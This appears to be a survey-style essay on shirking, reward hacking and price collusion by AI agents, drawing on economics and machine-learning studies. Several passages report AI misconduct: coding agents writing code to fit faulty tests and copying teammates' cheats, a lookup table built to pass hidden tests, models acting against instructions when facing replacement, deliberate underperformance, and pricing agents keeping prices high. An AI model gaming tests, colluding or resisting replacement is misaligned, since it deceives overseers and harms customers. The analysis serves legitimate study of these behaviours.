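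The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that profit sharing and penalties work by appealing to self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Developers might be able to give agents self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Kolt adds that when AI agents cause harm, the problem is often competence rather than motivation, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information in an unfamiliar situation.

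Many failures fit neither incompetence nor disloyalty. Codex had already written a genuine compiler that did better on the hidden tests, so incompetence does not fully explain the lookup table, and disloyalty is not needed to explain it. Better monitoring might have helped, but Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents that work at great speed and scale, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Employees may also behave better because they know someone is watching, but if a model doesn't care about being caught, monitoring helps only if somebody uses the results to stop the model, correct its work or retrain it.

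Rauba and colleagues are more optimistic about borrowing from economics. They divide the tools of mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with writing the rules of a game, into decision rules, which limit what can happen, and transfer rules, which assign rewards and penalties. The division is useful even to someone who shares Kolt's doubts. A decision rule, such as denying a coding agent access to the test files, works whether or not the agent wants anything, but a transfer rule, such as a promised payment, needs an agent that wants the payment or has learned to act as if it did.

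Rauba and colleagues think models may already have goals of their own. They cite simulations in which language models from several companies acted against their instructions when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals, and they interpret scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals, as an ordinary case of agency loss. The simulations presented the models with these situations directly, so they are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday work. But if a model did value its own continued operation, a task likely to end in its replacement would go against its interests, and c in the bonus formula would no longer be zero. The principal would then have to offer the model something it valued or limit what it could do.

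## Shirking when effort has no felt cost

Workers usually value their jobs, and economists have built theories of shirking around that fact. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that shirking comes from teamwork. When two men lift a heavy crate onto a lorry, nobody can tell from the result how hard each one lifted. A man who eases off gets the full benefit of doing less but bears only part of the loss. They proposed a supervisor who watches the team, can dismiss its members, and keeps whatever the team earns beyond their wages, which gives him a reason to watch carefully.

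Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why dismissal should frighten anyone. If a dismissed worker could start an identical job the next day, it would not. In their model, a worker does not shirk if the wage w satisfies

w ≥ u + e + e(a + b + r) / q.

Here u is unemployment benefit, e is the burden of effort, and q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers. The unemployed find work at rate a, jobs end for other reasons at rate b, and r measures how heavily workers discount the future. Suppose u and e are both 10, in thousands of dollars a year. Employers take an average of two years to catch a shirker (q = 0.5), the unemployed take an average of one year to find work (a = 1), b is 0.1 and r is 0.05. The wage must then be at least 43 to prevent shirking. If employers catch shirkers in one year instead of two, 31.5 is enough. If they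 still take two years but the unemployed find work in three months, the wage must be at least 103, because losing a job matters much less.

This remedy needs workers who dislike effort, have a job worth keeping, and think ahead. If e is zero, the condition becomes w ≥ u, and the threat of dismissal has nothing to deter. A company can replace a language model, but there is little reason to think the model loses anything by being replaced. Even so, several AI behaviours look like shirking, and they have different causes.

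### Penalties on length

Developers sometimes add a cost that works like a dislike of effort. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token uses computing time. To shorten the reasoning, Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers to mathematics problems a reward of 0 and correct ones a reward of

1 − α × f(length).

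The function f lies between 0 and 1 and rises with an answer's length, relative to the model's other correct answers to the same problem. The number α sets how much length reduces the reward. If α is 0.2, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average receives a reward of about 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter receives about 0.95. If the longer approach is right 90% of the time, the shorter approach has a higher expected reward as long as it is right more than about 81% of the time. A worker who disliked effort would make the same kind of trade, but here the developers chose the penalty for length, and the model need not dislike effort.

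With this reward, a model with 7 billion parameters used about half as many tokens on school mathematics, with similar accuracy. On competition problems it used 16% fewer tokens and became slightly more accurate. This is efficiency rather than shirking, because the model cut the most tokens where extra reasoning was least useful.

Such training can also make a model much less accurate. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a small model that solved 88.8% of a set of mathematics problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. In three runs, the reward depended on length for wrong answers as well as right ones. By the end of those runs, the model used 901 to 1,453 tokens and solved 62% to 66% of the problems.

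Lee and colleagues blame the training method, which compares several answers to the same problem and rescales the differences in reward. When all the answers are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and after rescaling, a difference of ten tokens can count as much as one of a thousand. This explanation is uncertain because one of two runs that ignored the length of wrong answers also collapsed, and the formula printed for the three runs deducts more for short wrong answers than for long ones, the reverse of what the explanation assumes.

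Whatever the cause, a worker who was saving effort would have stopped sooner. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of at most 0.3 for brevity, so a model that solved 66% of the problems could average at most 0.86. It had been earning at least 0.89 before training shortened anything. (This leaves out a separate reward for correct formatting and assumes that the training problems were about as hard as the test.)

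Short answers are weak evidence of shirking. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, notes that an output may be short because the request was easy or because the model guessed something popular.

### Lazy agents

In reinforcement learning, a "lazy agent" contributes almost nothing to its team but shares the team's reward, like a man who leaves his teammates to push a crate. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the usual explanation for why people do this, which is that a member of a team of n bears the full cost of extra effort but receives only 1/n of the benefit. In a team of six, if effort costs one member 5 and earns the team 12, his share is only 2, so he doesn't make the effort. Tripling the value of success raises his share to 6, which is more than the effort costs him.

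Agents can become lazy even if effort costs them nothing. Suppose agents A and B both receive 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, and B can either contribute or pass the task on untouched. Early in training, A is poor at the task, and B's contribution raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. After about ten trials of each action, this difference is twice its standard error, which is enough to distinguish it from luck. Later, A succeeds 90% of the time alone, and B's contribution raises this only to 92%, so the same test takes about 1,600 trials of each action. Until then, chance or a small bias in the training method can determine what B does. A score that separated B's contribution from A's would help, but tripling the reward would not, because it would magnify the random variation as much as the difference.

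In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one language-model agent plans and another reasons. The two take turns, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks or copied the planner. To measure each agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one message and recorded how much this changed the next message. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but afterwards the planner had much more than the reasoning agent.

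| Version | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 |
| After ReMA training | 74.4 |
| ReMA training plus an instruction not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' revised training | 78.4 |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three problems out of 500, so the measurements of influence are better evidence of laziness than the scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness partly to a step that divides an attempt's effect on the model by its number of turns. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter attempt counts three times as much. Attempts with empty replies tended to have fewer turns. The same division should also make training discourage short failures more strongly than long ones, contrary to their claim that short attempts also fare better when both fail.

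Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it, so the revised training also gave credit to messages that influenced later ones and rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helped. Both agents were the same model with different instructions, so there was no separate worker who gained from doing less.

Like human teams, teams of language models get less out of each member as they grow. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) links this to members giving similar answers, and explicitly does not call it social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in groups. The correlation between members' answers was 0.56 to 0.85 in debates between language models, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in human groups. By a standard formula, ten agents with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, however hard each works.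 *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) does use the term "cognitive loafing", but the behaviour it describes includes giving in to others instead of working out an answer, which a model could do without saving any effort.

### Giving up as people do

Models may also give short or careless answers because their pretraining text includes half-finished homework and replies from people who saw no point in trying. The nearest evidence is in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, where Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models that a task was probably too hard for them and that there was "no point in trying hard". The models wrote shorter and worse answers. A discouraged employee might do the same, and a model could learn this pattern from such people's writing without feeling discouraged. But the prompt is also close to an instruction to make less effort, so the experiment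 cannot show whether the models were copying a human reaction or obeying.

### Tips and threats

If models did poor work out of reluctance, a bonus or a threat might improve it. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested both on five models, using 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. The prompts promised tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy or shut the model down. Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful effect overall. An email threatening a shutdown lowered the scores of two Gemini models, because they sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question.

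Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and nobody could predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. Some of this variation may be chance, because the researchers asked each question 25 times per prompt. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two prompts then has a standard error of about 14 points, so a few swings of 36 points are unsurprising among thousands of comparisons.

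In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 23 models and eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. Accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no bonus. They conclude that a language model has no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed process. The experiment only weakly supports this, because they had set models with adjustable reasoning effort to high, and average accuracy was already at least 90% on four of the eight tasks.

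Other evidence contradicts the conclusion. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough to predict 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges compared the texts without knowing what the model had been promised.

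When the promised outcome was one the model had ranked highly, its work won 51.2% of comparisons against work for an outcome it had ranked low, which is no better than chance. Adding a plain request to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, with a clear improvement in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could do better work and did when asked, but promising an outcome they had said they preferred didn't improve their work. Models can also underperform in ways that look deliberate, as they did here when winning would have funded something harmful.

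Promised rewards affect what models choose more than how well they perform. In Nahum and colleagues' study, a promised $1,000 made models more likely to pick a task but did not reliably improve their performance on it. Similarly, some models in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game chose whichever action had the higher stated payoff. A model can use a stated reward to choose between options, but the reward contains no information about how to do the task better.

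### Punishment as an example to others

Employers also punish shirkers as a warning to the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether this works on AI agents, mostly with the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Stopping would have been less work than cheating.

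Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code. The figures below come from several experiments whose instructions differed slightly.

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with no mention of how the system accepts work | 6% |
| Nothing, but agents knew that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 33% |
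| A cheat with no verdict, and no mention of how the system accepts work | 64% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a notice that an audit had reversed this and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents that saw a teammate penalised for cheating cheated about twice as often as agents with an empty record and the same information about acceptance. If they responded mainly to deterrence, they should have cheated less. The notice reporting the penalty reduced cheating from 96% to 68% within that experiment, but it also withdrew the acceptance, so the penalty itself may have had no effect.

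Imitation fits better, though an example can influence an agent in two ways. It can show the agent how to cheat, as when an anonymous cheat raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. It can also lead the agent to infer that cheating is allowed, which Vaid thinks explains why accepted cheats spread so much more than rejected ones.

Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The agents may have taken that sentence as permission, but it also told them what would succeed, so they may have been responding to a payoff. It is harder to explain by payoffs alone why a note admitting that the test was faulty reduced GPT-4.1's copying of an accepted cheat from 86% to 44%, since the cheat would still have passed.

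An employer who relies on deterrence should publicise the penalty, but doing so with these agents would also show them a cheat they could imitate. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps. When the record gave no verdict, warnings from honest agents, which named the faulty test and the rule, reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

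The models' parameters did not change during these experiments, so the influence came through the text each agent read. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the conversation, 70% cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The effect did not appear in every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

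### Inability, habit and withholding

A model may do poor work because it can't do better, because it has learned to work that way, or because it is holding back due to the consequences it expects. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | If the prompt plainly asks for thorough work | If poor work no longer brings any advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Little improvement, even with good examples and more time | No change |
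| Habit | Usually an improvement | Little change, unless the new wording resembles text that accompanied better work |
| Withholding | An improvement only if obeying suits the model's aim | An improvement, even in unfamiliar situations |

Habit fits Zhou and Ackerman's main results best, because asking for better work improved the work, while changing the promised outcome did not. Inability is a poor explanation for the reduced contribution of ReMA's reasoning agent, because the agent had contributed more before training and an instruction restored some of its influence.

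A model's stated reasons are less decisive evidence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help one another without losing anything, and helping always served their goal. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever wrote about withholding help, yet its team did badly, which suggests a lack of competence. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, and the paper attributes failures like o3's to deliberate strategy. But o3 gained nothing by bargaining in that setting, so it may have been repeating how people talk in business negotiations. Researchers could check by comparing how often o3 bargains in games where withholding help would benefit it and in games where it would not. If it bargained equally often in both, habit would be the better explanation.

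## Collusion between pricing algorithms

To test how pricing algorithms keep prices high, economists have forced one seller's program to change its price and observed whether the rival's response made the change unprofitable. Whether the results count as collusion depends on the definition, and at least three are in use.

### Three meanings of collusion

Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by anticipating each other's reactions, is not unlawful in itself in the United States, because courts look for an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that courts cannot read sellers' minds and have trouble telling tacit collusion from independent decisions. A remedy is also hard to find. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors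 would probably react.

Many economists use Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion as "a reward-punishment scheme" that gives firms a reason to keep prices above the competitive level. The definition doesn't require firms to make an agreement, but high prices alone don't meet it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues adopt it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) because sellers can also overcharge by mistake. They expect firms to discard programs that make large mistakes.

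The loosest definition of collusion covers any price above the competitive level. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak used the word this way in 2008, when they found that learning programs restricted output and so raised prices. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, so deterrence cannot explain the result in those cases.

Suppose two petrol stations charge a high price. If the owners arranged this by telephone, a court would call it collusion. If there was no such arrangement, but each has learned that the other matches every price cut, Harrington would call it collusion but a court would not. If neither has ever found out what a price cut would earn, only the loosest definition of collusion applies.

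### A market run by two programs

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each action in each situation. Usually it takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes it takes one at random. In the experiment, two programs sold similar products and chose among fifteen prices. Each could see both prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period it revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

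new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate, α, was 0.15 and the weight on the future, δ, was 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate in the next situation is 6.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The programs experimented less and less, choosing prices at random about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

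Each unit cost 1 to supply. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each per period, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.337 on each. Over 1,000 sessions, the programs earned about 0.32 each per period, 85% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. This share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78 and earning 0.323 each. Cutting to about 1.6 raised the first program's profit to 0.355 for one period, a gain of 0.032. The rival responded by charging about 1.54. When both charge that price, each earns only 0.250, so the first program loses 0.073 in the next period alone. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods, and the forced cut was unprofitable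 overall in more than 95% of cases.

When the forced cut was small, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would produce this pattern, but a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not. They also found that prices were close to competitive when the programs had no memory and so could not respond to a cut. When δ was 0.35, so that future losses mattered much less, the profit gain was only 16%.

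A program can retaliate in this way without intending to. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in a simpler market learned a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two petrol stations follow this rule and one undercuts the other, the one that lost customers lowers its price too. Both then do badly, so both return to the high price. To an observer, this would look like a week of punishment followed by forgiveness, although each station had only reacted to its own last result.

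### Whether the retaliation deters anything

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched learning off and examined the finished tables. When they forced one program to cut its price, prices showed the familiar drop and recovery, but the same happened when they forced it to raise its price. When they made one program charge the monopoly price, which should benefit a colluding rival, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. These results do not rule out a punishment scheme, since a rule that punishes every departure from the usual price could also keep prices high. However, human cartels are not known to punish members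 for charging more.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Once learning is off, the last two prices determine the next two, so the market follows a fixed route from each of the 225 situations. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every route led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation.

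A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best possible plan against each finished rival, which could include several price changes timed to the rival's reactions. Their most damaging result is that this plan raised profit by 17.5% on average, and that at least one program had a profitable plan in every pair but one.

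This is hard to reconcile with the original report that each program was already making its best response to the other in about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check covered only single departures from the usual prices, after which the program returned to its old strategy. The two studies also trained their programs differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%.

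No real competitor would have its rival's complete table, so firms could not easily make these gains. But Harrington's definition requires that the scheme make undercutting unprofitable, and this scheme does so only for the simplest kind. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, each program had tried every price in every situation about twenty times by chance. Many of these trials took place while the rival was also experimenting, so the results were a poor guide to how the rival would behave once it had finished learning.

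The effect of δ is the best remaining evidence for deterrence, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only one value of it. Prices fall when the programs give less weight to future profits, and it is not obvious why they would if the threat of future losses had no effect. But changing δ also changes how quickly a program learns, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge. The retaliation probably helps keep prices up, but it is far from a complete deterrent.

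Collusion also depends on which programs are paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried this with programs that were still learning. Profit gains dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time. A firm that trains its program in private therefore can't expect it to collude immediately with another firm's program, though the two may learn to.

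### High prices from learning errors

Two sellers may also keep prices high because neither has learned how much it would earn by undercutting the other. Suppose the two petrol stations each earn 5 a week when both charge a high price and 2 when both charge a low one, while a station that undercuts the other earns 8. Each station records only what it earned at the price it charged, and they happen to change prices at about the same time. Each will then record about 5 for the high price and 2 for the low one, and so keep its price high. A station that could also work out what it would have earned at the price it didn't charge would soon record 8 for undercutting.

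John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested this difference in feedback and found, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that programs that optimize only for immediate profit reach competitive prices if they update their estimates for every price, including those they did not charge. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the way programs explore also matters, and that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion even when they update only one estimate at a time.

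Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found that prices can stay high even when programs remember no past prices and so cannot punish each other. The errors in two programs' estimates can become correlated, as in the petrol station example, and hold prices up. They call this spontaneous coupling. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, ran a similar experiment, using a set-up based on work by Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz. Two programs without memory competed for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. In most runs they settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The programs started with optimistic estimates and then experimented only 1% of the time, which may be why they did not become competitive as Calvano and colleagues' memoryless programs did.

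Both mechanisms appear in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulates a financial market. Several Q-learning traders are given an asset's true value. If they all trade aggressively on this information, the price moves quickly towards that value and their profits shrink, so they earn more if they all hold back. Other investors also trade, some of them at random, and the random trades are called noise.

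When there is little noise and prices reflect the asset's value poorly, the trading programs learn to hold back until the price moves unusually far from its expected level, and then trade aggressively for a time. This works as a punishment, because a large price movement suggests that somebody has traded too much. When there is more noise or prices reflect value better, Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain such a scheme. The programs still earn more than competitive profits, because of a bias in how they learn. An aggressive strategy gives more variable results, and a program that has bad luck with it may never try it again. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps using the strategy and later results average the luck out. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial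 stupidity".

Reducing noise in the market raises the profits that depend on punishment, because the traders can detect deviations more easily, but lowers those that depend on biased learning. Giving more weight to the future raises the profits from punishment and hardly affects those from biased learning. Tests like these are better evidence of punishment than a single forced price change, because they vary the conditions that deterrence needs.

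| Experiment | Agreement | Reward and punishment | High prices or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers with memory | No | Yes for Calvano and colleagues, incomplete for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Yes |
| Q-learning sellers without memory | No | No | Yes, in some set-ups |
| Traders with low noise and inefficient prices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Traders with high noise or efficient prices | No | No | Yes |

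### The dispute over collusion without threats

Calvano and colleagues assume that high prices come either from punishment or from a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without either. In their market, the cheaper of two sellers gets the customer, who will pay up to 1, and supplying the product costs nothing. Competition would push the price close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. The other chooses its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts, so it cannot threaten the learner.

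In an invented example with prices in steps of 0.01, the fixed seller charges 0.50 half the time and 1.00 half the time. If the learner charges 0.49, it always makes the sale and earns 0.49. If it charges 0.99, it makes the sale half the time and earns 0.495 on average, the most it can earn. Once the learner settles on 0.99, the fixed seller makes the sale only when it charges 0.50, and earns 0.25 on average. The customer pays 0.745 on average.

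Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that something similar happens with any no-regret learner. If the other seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. The proofs guarantee only a small fraction, but numerical results suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that if the learner has no swap regret, the other seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that makes the pair an equilibrium, so neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm.

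Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the mathematics but denies that this is collusion, because collusion requires both parties to be complicit. The learner only sets the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm would. If that counted as collusion, a seller could not avoid colluding. Only the fixed seller behaves non-competitively. In the example, it earns an average of 0.25 per round but could earn 0.98 in one round by charging 0.98 when the learner charges 0.99. It doesn't do so because the learner would eventually lower its own price in response.

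The two sides mean different things by optimising. For Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a seller optimises if no other algorithm would earn it more over the whole contest, taking the rival's reactions into account. For Hartline, competitive conduct means making the best reply within each round, and he thinks regulators need to prevent strategic planning across rounds. The theorem shows that a ban on threats would not guarantee competitive prices. Hartline's reply shows that blame need not fall on both sellers, but customers are no better off. He concedes that regulators may struggle to distinguish a seller who manipulates the market from one who prices badly, and concludes that they must regulate both.

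Hartline treats a seller as complicit if it consistently passes up better replies, whatever its state of mind. An auditor can in principle measure whether a seller does this.

### An audit based on swap regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed such an audit in 2024. A seller counts as competitive if its swap regret approaches zero, and if all sellers meet this standard, prices cannot stay above the competitive range. The auditor doesn't need the program's code or evidence of intentions. Breyer's question also becomes easier to answer, because a regulator can require an algorithm to make good replies in each round, which no court could sensibly demand of a human manager.

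Swap regret takes the rival's price as given, so auditors don't have to determine whether retaliation deters anyone. A seller fails the audit if it keeps charging 1.78 when 1.6 would earn more, whether it was deterred by retaliation or never learned that a cut would raise its profit. The fixed seller in the dispute over threats would also fail, and the learner would pass if it had no swap regret.

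To measure regret, the auditor has to estimate how much the seller would have earned at other prices. The seller's program records its price and sales in each round, along with the probability it gave to each price. Like the Exp3 algorithm, the auditor gives extra weight to results from rarely used prices, so a sale at a price with a probability of 10% counts ten times. The original method required programs to try every price occasionally, but the 2025 refinement does not. If a seller never charges some price, the auditor assumes that it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. This may disadvantage the seller by overstating its regret.

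A standard based on ordinary regret would be easier to meet, but sellers can meet it and still keep prices high. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival so that both charge and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, although neither has any ordinary regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that two mean-based no-regret learners reach competitive prices in the simplest market, where the cheaper seller gets every customer, but this result does not extend to every market.

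Even the stricter audit can miss high prices, mainly because the auditor does not know the seller's costs. The auditor tries every plausible cost and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. In the experiment with memoryless programs, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, because a price of 0.60 is more reasonable for a seller with higher costs. With a limit of 0.006, this seller would pass if the auditor considered 0.30 plausible, even though it would fail at its true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating costs in each market, or requiring software companies to record the costs that sellers enter. A seller can also pass while ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

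The audit may also fail a seller whose program is just bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because good algorithms are easily available. The amount of data required is a bigger practical obstacle. If a program chooses among ten possible prices up to 1, giving each a probability of at least 5%, and the regret limit is 0.01, their formula guarantees 95% reliability only after about seven billion rounds. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the method suits busy online markets much better than petrol stations.

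Some proposed laws would instead stop algorithms from exchanging information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that this would also prevent competitive learning. In its main example, one action earns 0.5 per round in the first half of a game and loses 1 per round in the second, while another loses 1 per round and then earns 1. Over 1,000 rounds no single action earns more than 0, but a learner with no swap regret earns at least 250, because past rounds help it predict later ones. The paper proves that, in some games, two competitive learners cannot avoid giving each other such useful information. This is a good argument against a complete ban on implicit communication, but a weaker one against California's AB 325, which the paper also criticises, because that law prohibits the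 use of shared algorithms only where there is agreement or coercion.

### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Many firms use simpler methods than Q-learning. They estimate from past sales how demand depends on their own price, and charge whatever price looks most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this can raise prices if the estimate leaves out what rivals charge.

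Suppose a seller's sales are

100 − 2 × own price + rival's price,

and supplying the product costs nothing. Two competing sellers would each charge 33.3 and earn about 2,222. But if their prices have always moved together, a seller that looks only at its own records sees sales fall by 1, not 2, each time its price rises by 1. It concludes that its sales are 100 − price and charges 50, which is the monopoly price. Both sellers then earn 2,500. Either could earn about 2,813 by cutting its price to 37.5, but nothing in its records suggests this.

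In Baek and colleagues' model, this correlation arises without being built in. Each seller begins by trying random prices independently of the others. If the sellers' average starting prices are fairly similar and all on the same side of the competitive price, their later adjustments tend to go in the same direction. This creates a correlation that does not fade, and prices end up above the competitive level. With two sellers, more than a quarter of the possible combinations of starting averages lead to this result. High prices also appeared in simulations with more realistic demand and differing apartments, based on the Greater Boston rental market.

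In Wu and Zeevi's model (*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, 2026), sellers keep adding independent random changes to their prices instead of experimenting only at the start. If these changes stay large enough, they break the correlation and prices become competitive, even if every seller ignores its rivals. If the changes shrink too quickly, prices can settle almost anywhere, which is consistent with Baek and colleagues' findings.

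Wu and Zeevi also let sellers choose whether to include rivals' prices in their estimates. Sellers that include them learn the true demand and earn more than those that don't, so every seller has a reason to switch, and prices become competitive once all of them have switched. This assumes that sellers compare the two methods properly. A firm earning 2,500 instead of 2,222 may see no reason to look for a better method.

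The right remedy therefore depends on what is keeping prices high. Hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs would make retaliation harder, but it would also force every seller to use the kind of estimate that led Baek and colleagues' sellers to overcharge. Requiring programs to keep experimenting independently would help those sellers discover that a lower price would earn them more. It would help less if rivals do retaliate, because the experiments would then confirm that cutting prices reduces profit.

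## Collusion between language models that give reasons

A Q-learning program stores only a table of estimated profits, so economists have to infer from its prices whether retaliation deters it from cutting them. Language models also write plans, and some of these plans give the risk of a price war as a reason for keeping prices high. If a manager had written them, a court might treat them as evidence of intent. Whether they are evidence of a model's intent depends partly on how the plans are connected to the prices it sets.

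### Price wars in the plans

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the founding experiment. It used the two-seller market from Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning study, but with OpenAI's GPT-4 setting both sellers' prices for 300 periods. Each agent's prompt gave its cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was a program. GPT-4 keeps no memory between requests, so each agent also wrote down plans and insights, which went into its next prompt as notes from "a previous copy of yourself".

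The researchers compared two prompts that both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first also warned against undermining profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, agents given the first prompt also said that a lower price would sell more, so the second prompt's statement about undercutting would not have been new information to them.

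In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices, but only 29% of runs with the second prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 76% with the first. There is therefore better evidence that the prompt's wording affects prices than that any request for long-run profit produces high prices. However, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

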